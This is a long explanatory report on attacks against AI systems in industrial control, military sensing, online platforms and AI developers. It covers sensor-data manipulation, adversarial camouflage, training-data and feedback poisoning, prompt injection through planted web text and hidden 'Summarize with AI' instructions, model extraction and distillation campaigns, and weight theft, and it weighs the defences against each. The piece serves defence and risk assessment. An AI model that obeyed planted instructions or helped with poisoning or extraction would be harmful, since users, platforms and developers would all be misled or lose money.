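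| Business networks | Planning work, analysing data from the plant | Managers make poor plans |

Suppose a model controls the pump that fills a water tank. Each minute, it forecasts the water level by adding the change it expects from inflow and outflow to the level sensor's previous reading. It raises an alarm if the new reading differs from the forecast by more than 3 cm. If an attacker suddenly makes the sensor read 50 cm too low, the alarm goes off.

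If the attacker instead lowers the reading by an extra 1 cm each minute, every reading is only 1 cm below the forecast, because the forecast starts from the previous false reading. After 100 minutes the sensor reads a metre too low without setting off the alarm, and the pump may be adding water to a full tank.

A more accurate forecasting model wouldn't solve this, because it would still start from false data. The operator could add up the forecast errors over an hour, since 60 errors in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. This could also reveal a slowly failing sensor, which is more common than sabotage.

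False data could also mislead a power grid's demand forecast, which the operator uses to decide how much electricity to generate. Thapa and colleagues describe how a poisoned forecast could lead the operator to generate too much or too little electricity. In their scenario, protective switches then disconnect equipment, and the disturbance spreads until several systems fail.

Causing a blackout by corrupting a demand forecast is harder than it sounds, because grids keep spare capacity for ordinary forecast errors and broken generators. If a grid has 800 megawatts in reserve, a forecast that is 300 megawatts too low costs money but doesn't have to cut anyone off. The attacker would have to cause a much larger error, which staff might notice by comparing the forecast with demand on a similar day, or wait until another failure had used up the reserve.

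Thapa and colleagues offer no experiment or real incident in which a false forecast caused an outage. Only 23 of the 226 sources in their review dealt with failures that spread between systems, and Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence as sparse. Their concern about shared models seems stronger. If several utilities install the same compromised update, they could make the same mistake at once, and a reserve planned for one or two failures might not be enough.

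They also imagine an AI assistant that reads manuals and incident reports for a grid operator. An attacker alters one of the documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which an operator who is short of time accepts. CISA advises that operators almost certainly should not use language models to make safety decisions.

### Attacking the model or the control network

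An attacker who wants to damage a plant can feed false data to a model or break into the control network and operate the equipment directly.

| | False data for the model | Break-in to the control network |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | A sensor, an outside data feed or the training data | A controller or an operator's account |
| How he causes damage | The model has to respond as he hopes | He opens a valve or a circuit breaker directly |
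| What staff may suspect | A faulty sensor or a bad forecast | An intruder, if they keep and read the logs |
| Main protection | Separate readings and limits on what the model can do | Separate networks, secure logins and monitoring |

In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers without needing to fool an AI model. Staff restored the power within hours, largely by operating switches manually.

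*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than attacks that depend on the mathematics of the model. This conclusion assumes the attacker already has access to the system, and gaining access is often the hardest part. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a review for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice to water utilities, adds that attackers increasingly target control systems.

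For most plants, protecting the control network should therefore come before making models more robust. That priority can change when a model relies on data from outside the network, such as weather reports, electricity prices or readings from customers' meters, because an attacker with no access to circuit breakers may still be able to alter that data. Attackers can also manipulate equipment and falsify readings at the same time. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while playing back normal readings to the operators.

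Installing AI can also give intruders another way in, for example when a supplier's maintenance model needs a constant internet connection. CISA recommends that plants send data out to such systems without giving them permanent access to the control network. A plant can then use the model's forecasts without letting anyone who compromises the model reach the machinery.

### The case for attacks on military AI

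A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately, and the experts in the Delphi study also rated national security highly vulnerable. States can spend years preparing an attack they use once. They may also capture an enemy drone and extract its model, which gives them white-box access.

Poisoning could also be useful to a state. An army training a model to recognise enemy tanks needs pictures of them, and the enemy controls how the tanks look and where they are parked. The enemy could paint an unusual marking on all its tanks in peacetime, so that the model learns to rely on it, and then remove the marking when war begins. The army could reduce this risk by training on pictures of the same type of tank in other countries, or on pictures with the markings edited out.

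### RAND's tests of simpler deception

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) argues that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies. The study, done for the US research organisation RAND, uses the hypothetical case of an army trying to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, radar and eavesdropping.

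For the camera test, the researchers put printed patterns on and around a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models, which is the best case for an attacker. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the details. To work at the distances at which military aircraft often operate, the patterns might have to be as large as a football field.

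Even a pattern that worked 99% of the time might not hide a moving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. As with the road signs, this assumes that the pattern fails independently in each frame. If it hid the vehicle from one angle for a minute, the track would have a minute-long gap.

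The radar test was a computer simulation in which Zhang and colleagues added the reflection from a one-foot metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. The model's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, then returned to 56 after they retrained it on such images. A bright reflection may also draw attention to the object the army wants to hide.

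For eavesdropping, one study compared a sophisticated attack on speech software with three crude ways of spoiling a recording, measuring how often a model correctly identified Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack (Carlini-Wagner) | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

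Lowering the sampling rate by only 10% did far more damage than the sophisticated attack, and people couldn't hear the difference. But the comparison is unfair because the sophisticated attack is designed to make software write down the wrong words, not to disguise the speaker. It can succeed at that every time when the attacker knows the model and delivers the recording digitally. So the test shows that crude methods can work very well, but not that they would beat an attack built to disguise the speaker.

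Zhang and colleagues also describe a newer attack on speaker recognition that doesn't require knowledge of the model. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air in laboratory tests. They concluded that attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use, although the tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker close to the microphone.

### How far RAND's argument reaches

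RAND's argument is strongest for hiding a vehicle from a distant camera. A camouflage net or a roof can do this without the defender knowing anything about the enemy's model, and also works against human observers. But small attack drones fly much closer and may come within the range at which the printed patterns worked. A pattern that confuses a drone for its last few seconds could save the vehicle.

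Zhang and colleagues left out decoys, poisoning and digital changes to sensor data. Decoys may be easier to use than patterns that hide things, since an army can benefit if its enemy wastes missiles on even a few of them. An inflatable tank, for example, is cheap and requires no machine learning. Poisoning avoids the problem of distance.

Later work gives RAND's position only limited support. The 2025 survey of cyber and supply-chain threats also states that academic attacks often ignore practical conditions, but it is not an independent test because it cites RAND's study as evidence, along with the survey of practitioners' access described earlier. A military buyer would learn more by testing its own sensors at the distances and heights where it plans to use them.

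The buyer should also find out how quickly it can update its models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update can take hours, while training people to work differently takes weeks. An attack may work only once if the defender recognises it, but the defender may not realise until much later that it has missed a target.

### Cheaper protection than a more robust model

A more robust model is less likely to produce wrong outputs. Independent sensors, physical limits and manual fallback reduce the harm from a wrong output, whether an attacker or a broken sensor caused it, so they have some benefit even if no attack happens.

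The operator of the water tank could install a float switch near the top to cut power to the pump when the water reaches it. It works however low the false reading is, as long as it connects directly to the pump. If the switch's signal travels over the same network as the level sensor's, an intruder could falsify both.

Combining different types of sensor can give the same protection. A printed pattern that fools a camera won't normally fool a radar. If each misses one object in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same object only one time in 10,000. The second sensor adds much less protection if the same conditions cause errors in both.

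The software also has to combine the sensors properly. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona, though nobody had attacked the car. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

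Physical limits help when a system can do its job without the power to cause a disaster. A water company can choose a chemical pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. A driverless shuttle takes about 11 seconds to cover 50 metres at 10 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, and hits with only 16% of the energy. The lower speed may be acceptable on a hospital campus but not on a motorway.

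Manual fallback suits slower processes, such as treating water or heating a building. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff can check the AI's output against separate thermometers and vibration sensors, or inspect the equipment themselves. They also need regular practice running the plant without AI, because people who rely on it can forget how.

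Stopping production at every alarm can be expensive. A detector that checks for false data once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks would produce about 526 false alarms a year. If each one stopped production at a cost of $5,000, the plant would lose about $2.6 million a year. An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to halt production. If the process leaves enough time, the plant could save money by having staff check a second sensor before they stop production.

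For a car at motorway speed, neither a slow handover to the driver nor sudden braking is reliably safe, so a more robust detector, combined with radar and maps, is easier to justify. The manufacturer can also spread the detector's cost over every car it sells, whereas a water company with a single tank would probably do better to buy the float switch.

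## Online platforms and retailers: users who distort training data

Online platforms train their models on what users do. A spam filter learns from the messages people report, and a recommender, the model that chooses which products or videos to show, learns from what people click and buy. Anyone who can open an account can therefore supply training data. A power company can keep strangers off its control network, but a platform needs them to use its service, so poisoning is a routine problem for platforms.

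Poisoning training data costs less on online platforms and retail sites than at a bank. To poison a bank's fraud model, a criminal has to make real payments that nobody disputes, while clicks and reports are free. A seller who moves up an online shop's rankings can also gain customers the same day.

### From fake clicks to a higher ranking

Suppose a shop ranks kettles by how often the people who see each one click on it. It regularly retrains its model on the clicks since the last retraining. A seller could move his kettle up like this:

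1. He buys 50 accounts.
2. Each account searches for kettles, ignores the other products and clicks on his.
3. The shop records every click as a sign that a shopper preferred this kettle.
4. At the next retraining, the model raises its estimate of how often people will click on it.
5. The kettle moves to the top of the page, where more honest shoppers see it. Their clicks go into the next round of training.

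The last step can keep the kettle near the top after the seller stops. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so a model that doesn't correct for position will wrongly count some of those clicks as a real preference.

A spammer can use the same loop by sending messages to accounts he controls, having each account report them as "not spam", and waiting for the filter to learn from the reports. Accounts are easy to get. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which covers Google's work against abuse, describes active black-market forums that sell them.

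### What 50 accounts can do

In this simple model, the click rate that the shop learns is

learned click rate = (honest clicks + fake clicks) / (honest views + fake views)

Suppose 1,000 honest shoppers see the kettle each day and 4% click on it, while the top kettle has a click rate of 6%. For one day, each of the seller's accounts views and clicks on the kettle ten times. The shop can limit how many of those clicks it counts.

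| Fake accounts | Clicks counted per account | Days between retrainings | Fake share of accounts | Learned click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 28 | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 4.8% | 36.0% |

If the shop retrains its model weekly and doesn't limit clicks per account, a seller can put the kettle first with fewer than 1% of the accounts. If the shop counts only one click per account, the seller needs 149 accounts instead of 15 to pass the top kettle. The share of fake data matters here because the model averages fake clicks with honest ones, unlike in the language-model backdoors described earlier, where a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough.

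Retraining less often dilutes a one-day burst of fake clicks, but it doesn't help if the seller clicks every day, and it leaves a poisoned ranking in place for longer. A shop that retrains daily could drop the fake clicks after a day, although the honest clicks they attracted might remain.

Deployed recommenders usually learn from each user's whole history. An attacker can create fake users who rate popular products much as other people do but give the attacker's product five stars, so the model starts recommending it to people with ordinary tastes. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes adding a written review to each rating, which makes the fake users more convincing to the model and to human readers.

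It is hard to tell from academic work how well such attacks would work against a large shop. *Spattack* (2025) points out that several published attacks assume the attacker can see all or much of the platform's record of who clicked on what. Outsiders rarely can, though a seller who only wants more clicks on their own product doesn't need that record.

### Gmail, Tay and the thumbs-up button

Some of the best evidence of deliberate poisoning comes from Gmail. Bursztein reports that advanced spammer groups regularly flagged huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say whether any worked. Researchers made SpamBayes, an open-source filter, unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages, but an attacker would have to file an enormous number of reports to account for 1% of Gmail's.

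Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case and is often described as data poisoning, but it is weaker evidence. Tay was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Some of the worst posts required no learning, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to.

Chatbots also collect feedback, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in an experiment that one ordinary user could exploit this. Because a language model gives varying answers to the same question, the attacker can write a prompt that sometimes produces a false claim, then upvote the answers that contain it and downvote the others. After training on this feedback, the model repeated invented facts to other users. The same method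 made it write less secure code and produce false financial news. A company with millions of users could give one person's votes very little weight, so the danger depends largely on how the company combines feedback.

Attackers can also use feedback to harm others. Bursztein describes a group from the web forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, and a black-market post about using Google to sabotage a competitor. He advises platforms never to penalise someone based on user reports alone. He also advises against assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for an innocent user to get that user punished.

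### Fake reviews

Fake reviews mislead readers and poison any model that learns from reviews or ratings. Trustpilot (2026), a large review site, reports removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025 (11% of those submitted), up from 4.5 million (7%) in 2024. Trustpilot attributes the increase to growth and better detection, so fraud may not have become more common. The figures also exclude fake reviews that Trustpilot missed.

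Software removed 91% of those reviews. A team of more than 200 specialists handled the rest, about 700,000 a year, or an average of up to 3,500 each.

Looking for accounts that share a device doesn't catch every fake reviewer. Legal 500's *Singapore’s Watchdog Takes Action Against Fake Review Provider And 45 Businesses* (2026) describes a seller that supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The seller used generative AI to write the reviews and paid people recruited on Telegram to post them on Google, Facebook, Yelp and Tripadvisor. These people presumably used their own phones and accounts, so each would have looked much like an ordinary customer.

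The penalties were light. The 45 businesses that admitted buying reviews agreed to stop, remove the fake ones and publish apologies for six months. The seller agreed to close the service and volunteered to give the proceeds to charity.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a rule against fake reviews, but its provisions on fake reviews cover only those who write, create, buy or sell them, according to Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026). A platform that only hosts fake reviews therefore seems to fall outside those provisions, and its main reason to remove them is that customers may stop trusting the site.

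### Pages that steer AI assistants

Shoppers increasingly ask AI assistants what to buy, and the assistants search the web for an answer. This gives sellers a reason to plant false text where an assistant will find it. Researchers often call this poisoning too, although the text reaches the model at the time of use, as in evasion, rather than during training.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested the idea on three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. For each of 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, they found the Reddit thread or other public page that the agents retrieved most often. In a simulation that left the real web unchanged, they then added about 13 words to that page's search result, recommending something such as a restaurant that doesn't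 exist.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the planted item | Share when the agent had retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Results varied widely by topic. Among reports for which an agent had retrieved the page, a fake roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100%, while a fake cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about dietary supplements, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

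These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Zhang and colleagues chose the pages by watching the agents' own searches, and they didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. They also couldn't test commercial products without publishing false information. User-generated pages made up 0.4% of the sources cited by OpenAI's research agent and 12.1% of those cited by Google's, so the risk may vary a lot between products. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit recognised that people were already attempting this attack on their forum.

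It can take even less effort when nobody else has written about a subject. A BBC reporter spent about 20 minutes on a web page that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how ChatGPT and Gemini then repeated his claim to be a champion. Almost nobody searches for that topic, so his page had no competition. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter mentions a more commercially relevant study, which found that when asked for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post ranking that company first about 44% of the time.

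Some companies also use prompt injection to try to influence an assistant's later answers. Microsoft (2026) found 31 legitimate businesses whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure how many worked.

Assistants that make purchases can lose their users' money directly. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine AI models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did, so the choice of model may matter more than the average rate.

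Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026). It can rank an offending site lower or remove it from search results. These penalties work against a company that writes its own misleading page, but if a rival's marketer plants a comment on a popular forum, demoting the forum would punish the wrong party.

An assistant could ignore user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes reports worse, but when they tried it on one agent, the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Such experience matters for restaurants, but an assistant that gives advice on supplements could probably do without it. Having a language model screen every user-generated page instead would increase the number of model calls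 by 7% to 11%.

### Cheap controls and their costs

Platforms can limit poisoning without making their models more complicated. Bursztein recommends limiting how much each account contributes to the training data, testing each new model on trusted examples, and comparing it with the old model before release. Platforms can also retrain less often and keep old versions.

| Control | What it limits | What it costs |
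|---|---|---|
| Less weight for each account | A few very active fake accounts | Honest heavy users have less influence |
| Less frequent retraining | Short bursts of fake activity | The model learns about new products and new spam later |
| A trusted test set | Broad damage to the model | Staff have to choose and update the examples |
| Comparison with the old model | Sudden changes in ranking | Staff have to check products that became popular honestly |
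| Rollback to an earlier model | How long the damage lasts | The platform loses what it has learned since |

A platform can also give less weight to each new report from the same account. If the first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4 and so on, the account's total influence never reaches 2, however many reports it makes. The same rule would reduce the influence of a careful volunteer who reports 50 real scams a day.

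The harm from slower retraining depends on what the model does. If a popular new kettle goes on sale the day after a monthly retraining, it would not be ranked properly until the next one, about four weeks later. That delay may be acceptable for kettles, but a spam campaign could be over before the filter had learned to recognise it. A platform could learn quickly from accounts with a long, honest record and more slowly from new ones, though this would disadvantage new users.

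Like overall accuracy figures, a trusted test set can miss a targeted attack. A test set without kettles, for example, won't show that one kettle has risen from tenth place to first. Comparing the old and new rankings would reveal the change.

Excluding suspicious accounts can affect many honest people. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 honest ones. If the platform bans them all, it removes more honest accounts than fake ones. If it only leaves their clicks out of the training data, most of the honest users won't notice.

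Some Amazon customers have experienced the harsher approach. *Amazon is blocking some users from seeing reviews* (Thubron) describes shoppers whom Amazon mistook for bots that copy reviews. They could see only eight reviews per product until they appealed, and one is reconsidering his Prime membership. Amazon called such cases isolated but wouldn't say how many there were.

### Evasion of content moderation

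Evasion is probably the most frequent attack on spam filters and on the models that remove banned posts, because everyone who posts something forbidden has a reason to try it. People misspell banned words or put them in a picture. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email had several attachments of the same type, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an earlier, hidden one with the names of reputable websites so that the filter would classify the message as legitimate.

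Bursztein describes services that criminals can pay to test a malicious file against every antivirus program, or to disguise files until no program detects them. As with payment models, it helps platforms to give attackers little feedback and to combine several kinds of detection. Bursztein adds that platforms should delay the feedback. Vague feedback also makes it harder for honest users to understand why a post disappeared and to appeal.

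On its site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky says that poisoning is far more dangerous than evasion for one of its spam models. It argues that attackers can't interact with this model directly because it is only one part of a larger filter. This seems too optimistic, since a spammer can still send test messages to their own address and see which arrive.

For spam filters and moderation, most platforms should rank evasion first and poisoning a close second. A disguised message works until the filter learns to recognise it, while successful poisoning can let through a whole category of messages. For recommenders and review rankings, poisoning should come first, since fake activity is the most direct way to change what they show.

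### Copying and privacy

Extraction usually matters less. A rival who copied a shop's recommender would lack the customer histories it needs to work well, and might prefer to copy the shop's public reviews and prices. Copying a spam filter is more useful, as the earlier email-filter case showed.

For most shops, as for most banks, privacy attacks on the model rank last, because being in the training data usually shows only that someone is a customer. A dating site or a forum for people with a particular illness should rank these attacks higher. Recommendations can also reveal purchases of rare products. If only two people have bought a book about a rare disease, a list of what its buyers also bought reveals a lot about those two people.

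### A small shop that uses a platform's model

When a small shop sells through a large marketplace, only the platform can limit accounts, delay retraining or restore an earlier model, but the shop loses sales if a rival's fake clicks push its products down. The shop may also be unable to see the damage. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that no dashboard shows a business whether an AI answer has cited it.

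The shop can check its ranking and reviews every week and keep dated screenshots to support a complaint. It can invite all its real customers to leave reviews, so ten false ones have less effect. An email list of past customers lets it reach buyers without relying on the ranking.

If the shop also runs a recommender on its own website, fake clicks would have a larger effect there because the site gets fewer honest ones. With 100 views of the kettle a day instead of 1,000, 50 accounts would raise the learned rate to 10.4% after a week, even if the shop counted only one click from each. But every product on the site belongs to the shop, so a rival would gain little by changing the products' order. The owner could rank products by completed sales, which cost money to fake, and spend the time saved checking reviews on the marketplace.

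## AI developers: copied and stolen models

An AI developer sells the use of its model, so a rival with a good copy can offer much the same service without paying for the research behind it. A bank whose fraud model leaks, by contrast, still has its customers and their deposits. A developer can retrain a model that gives wrong answers but can't take back a copy. Confidentiality therefore matters more than integrity for most developers, and extraction and weight theft are the first attacks to deal with.

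### How extraction works

Suppose a firm sells a model that identifies crop diseases from photos of leaves, and a rival wants to copy it. The rival could proceed like this:

1. It gathers 50,000 photos of leaves to use as queries.
2. It sends each photo to the service and records the answer, which may be the name of a disease or a probability for every disease the model knows.
3. It trains its own model to give the same answers.
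4. It sends new photos to both models and measures how often they agree.

Choosing queries to copy a model is easier in business than in much of the research, because a rival in the same trade already has data from the model's ordinary task. Grosse and colleagues note that most published attacks need specially designed queries, and that only one paper describes copying a model by sending it such data.

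To train the copy, the rival adjusts its parameters to

minimise −Σᵢ Σₖ *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) log *q*ₖ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the original gives to disease *k* in photo *i*, and *q*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) is the copy's. The sum is smallest when the two match. If the service returns only a name, the rival has to treat that disease as certain, even when the original gave 51% to rust and 49% to blight. A rival who sees the probabilities can recognize such borderline cases, and so usually needs fewer queries.

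Very simple models are the easiest to copy. Many scoring products multiply each fact about a customer by a weight and add up the results. With 20 facts, such a model might calculate its probability *p* from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

This score has 21 unknown numbers, so an attacker can solve for all of them with 21 well-chosen queries that return exact probabilities. A firm that sells a score like this can't rely on the general results against exact extraction for protection.

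A copy's accuracy can differ from how often it agrees with the original. If the original is right on 90% of photos and the copy agrees with it on 95%, the copy could be right on anything from 85% to 95%. A rival who wants to sell diagnoses cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to practise evasion needs the copy to agree with the original, including on the original's mistakes.

Copying a language model follows the same steps, except that the answers are text and the copy learns to predict each token. Worked reasoning is especially valuable, because the copy learns much less from the final answer to a sum than from the steps that led to it. The copier can also use the original model to grade the copy's attempts. Two language models rarely produce the same words, so copiers usually judge the copy by comparing the models' scores on standard tests. According to ASIS International, the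 White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that copies could appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. They may still be much worse at tasks that the benchmarks leave out.

Distillation is also a routine way to make cheaper models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes companies that compress their own large models into small ones, for example to run on a phone. These companies can train the small model on the large one's internal activations or full probabilities, while an outsider usually has only its text output.

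### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has published counts for most of the companies it accuses of copying them. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described larger campaigns.

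| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
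| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The periods differ so much in length that the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's July campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's average, although Alibaba's total is 12 times as large. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier accusation that Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the table's, so the two figures can't be added.

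The counts also don't show how much training data each company gained. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

Some of the harm fell on people outside the dispute. The forwarded requests included passwords, company documents and surveillance records, and Anthropic believes the customers probably didn't know where their data was going. The services that resell access to Claude also use stolen cards and access keys, which can leave a legitimate company with the bill.

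OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs". The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected new ways around its defences. Google Cloud points customers to a report on distillation by Google's threat intelligence group. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six firms and claim that they have taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024.

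The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, because several developers with separate records describe it. The evidence about who did it is harder to judge. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to requests, and matches with the public profiles of company staff, but outsiders can't inspect those records. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as an argument for them.

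The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. DeepSeek might have used it for later versions, but not in the period that the advisory gives. The agencies also conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. Scale alone can't establish this, since a company could make millions of requests and still make most of its progress through its own research.

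### The price of a copy

At list prices, the cost of the answers is

cost of answers = exchanges × tokens per answer × price per token

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic doesn't give the average answer length, so the estimates below use two assumed lengths.

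| Size of campaign | 2,000 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 exchanges | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 16 million exchanges | $1.6 million | $8 million |
| 151 million exchanges | $15.1 million | $75.5 million |

The requests would also add to the cost. But most of the campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models, which probably cost less than Fable, and anyone using stolen access keys pays even less.

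For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the most capable models have probably become more expensive to train since. But besides the answers, the copier needs chips, engineers and a capable model to train further, so distillation mainly replaces the research that gave the original its ability to reason and write code. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

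The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But ten billion tokens of answers at $50 per million would cost only $500,000, so including them might change the figure very little. The larger omission is what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good answers itself.

The saving can be just as large for a small product. If the crop-disease service charges two cents a photo, the rival can buy 50,000 answers for $1,000 and in effect acquire the firm's labelled data. Paying plant specialists $3 a photo to label the same pictures would cost $150,000.

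### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents OpenAI's complaint as one of theft. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described the campaigns as violations of the developers' terms of service.

The accused companies have said little in the available reporting. DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately answer Reuters in February. Alibaba hadn't replied to China's state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic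 later accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.

Tian is right that the training method is ordinary, but the dispute is mostly about how the companies obtained the answers. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud, whatever the answers are for. A customer who pays with his own card and then trains a competing model has more plausibly broken a contract. "Theft" fits that case poorly, because the developer still has its model and sold the answers willingly. US developers also trained their models on a great deal of writing without the writers' consent, which weakens any moral claim that learning from someone else's text is stealing.

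The distinction matters for a developer's budget because it affects what the developer can recover. A small firm can sue a local customer who broke its terms. It is much less likely to win damages from a company abroad that used false names and a chain of resellers, so against such a company it gets more from making the copying difficult.

### Stealing the weights

Weight theft requires an intrusion or a dishonest insider, while extraction needs only an account. But stolen weights give the thief an exact copy of the model, including abilities that the developer hasn't released. They also give him white-box access, which makes it easier to design attacks on the original.

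The developer's safeguards offer little protection once a model is stolen. Some of them, such as filters that screen requests and staff who ban abusive accounts, are outside the model and stay with the developer. The thief can train the model further to weaken its built-in refusals. A distilled copy also loses most safeguards, according to Anthropic, but a thief who steals the model itself starts with all of its abilities.

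People with authorized access can leak weights too, and protection against outside hackers does not prevent this. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It set out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and concluded that reaching the top level would take far more investment over several years.

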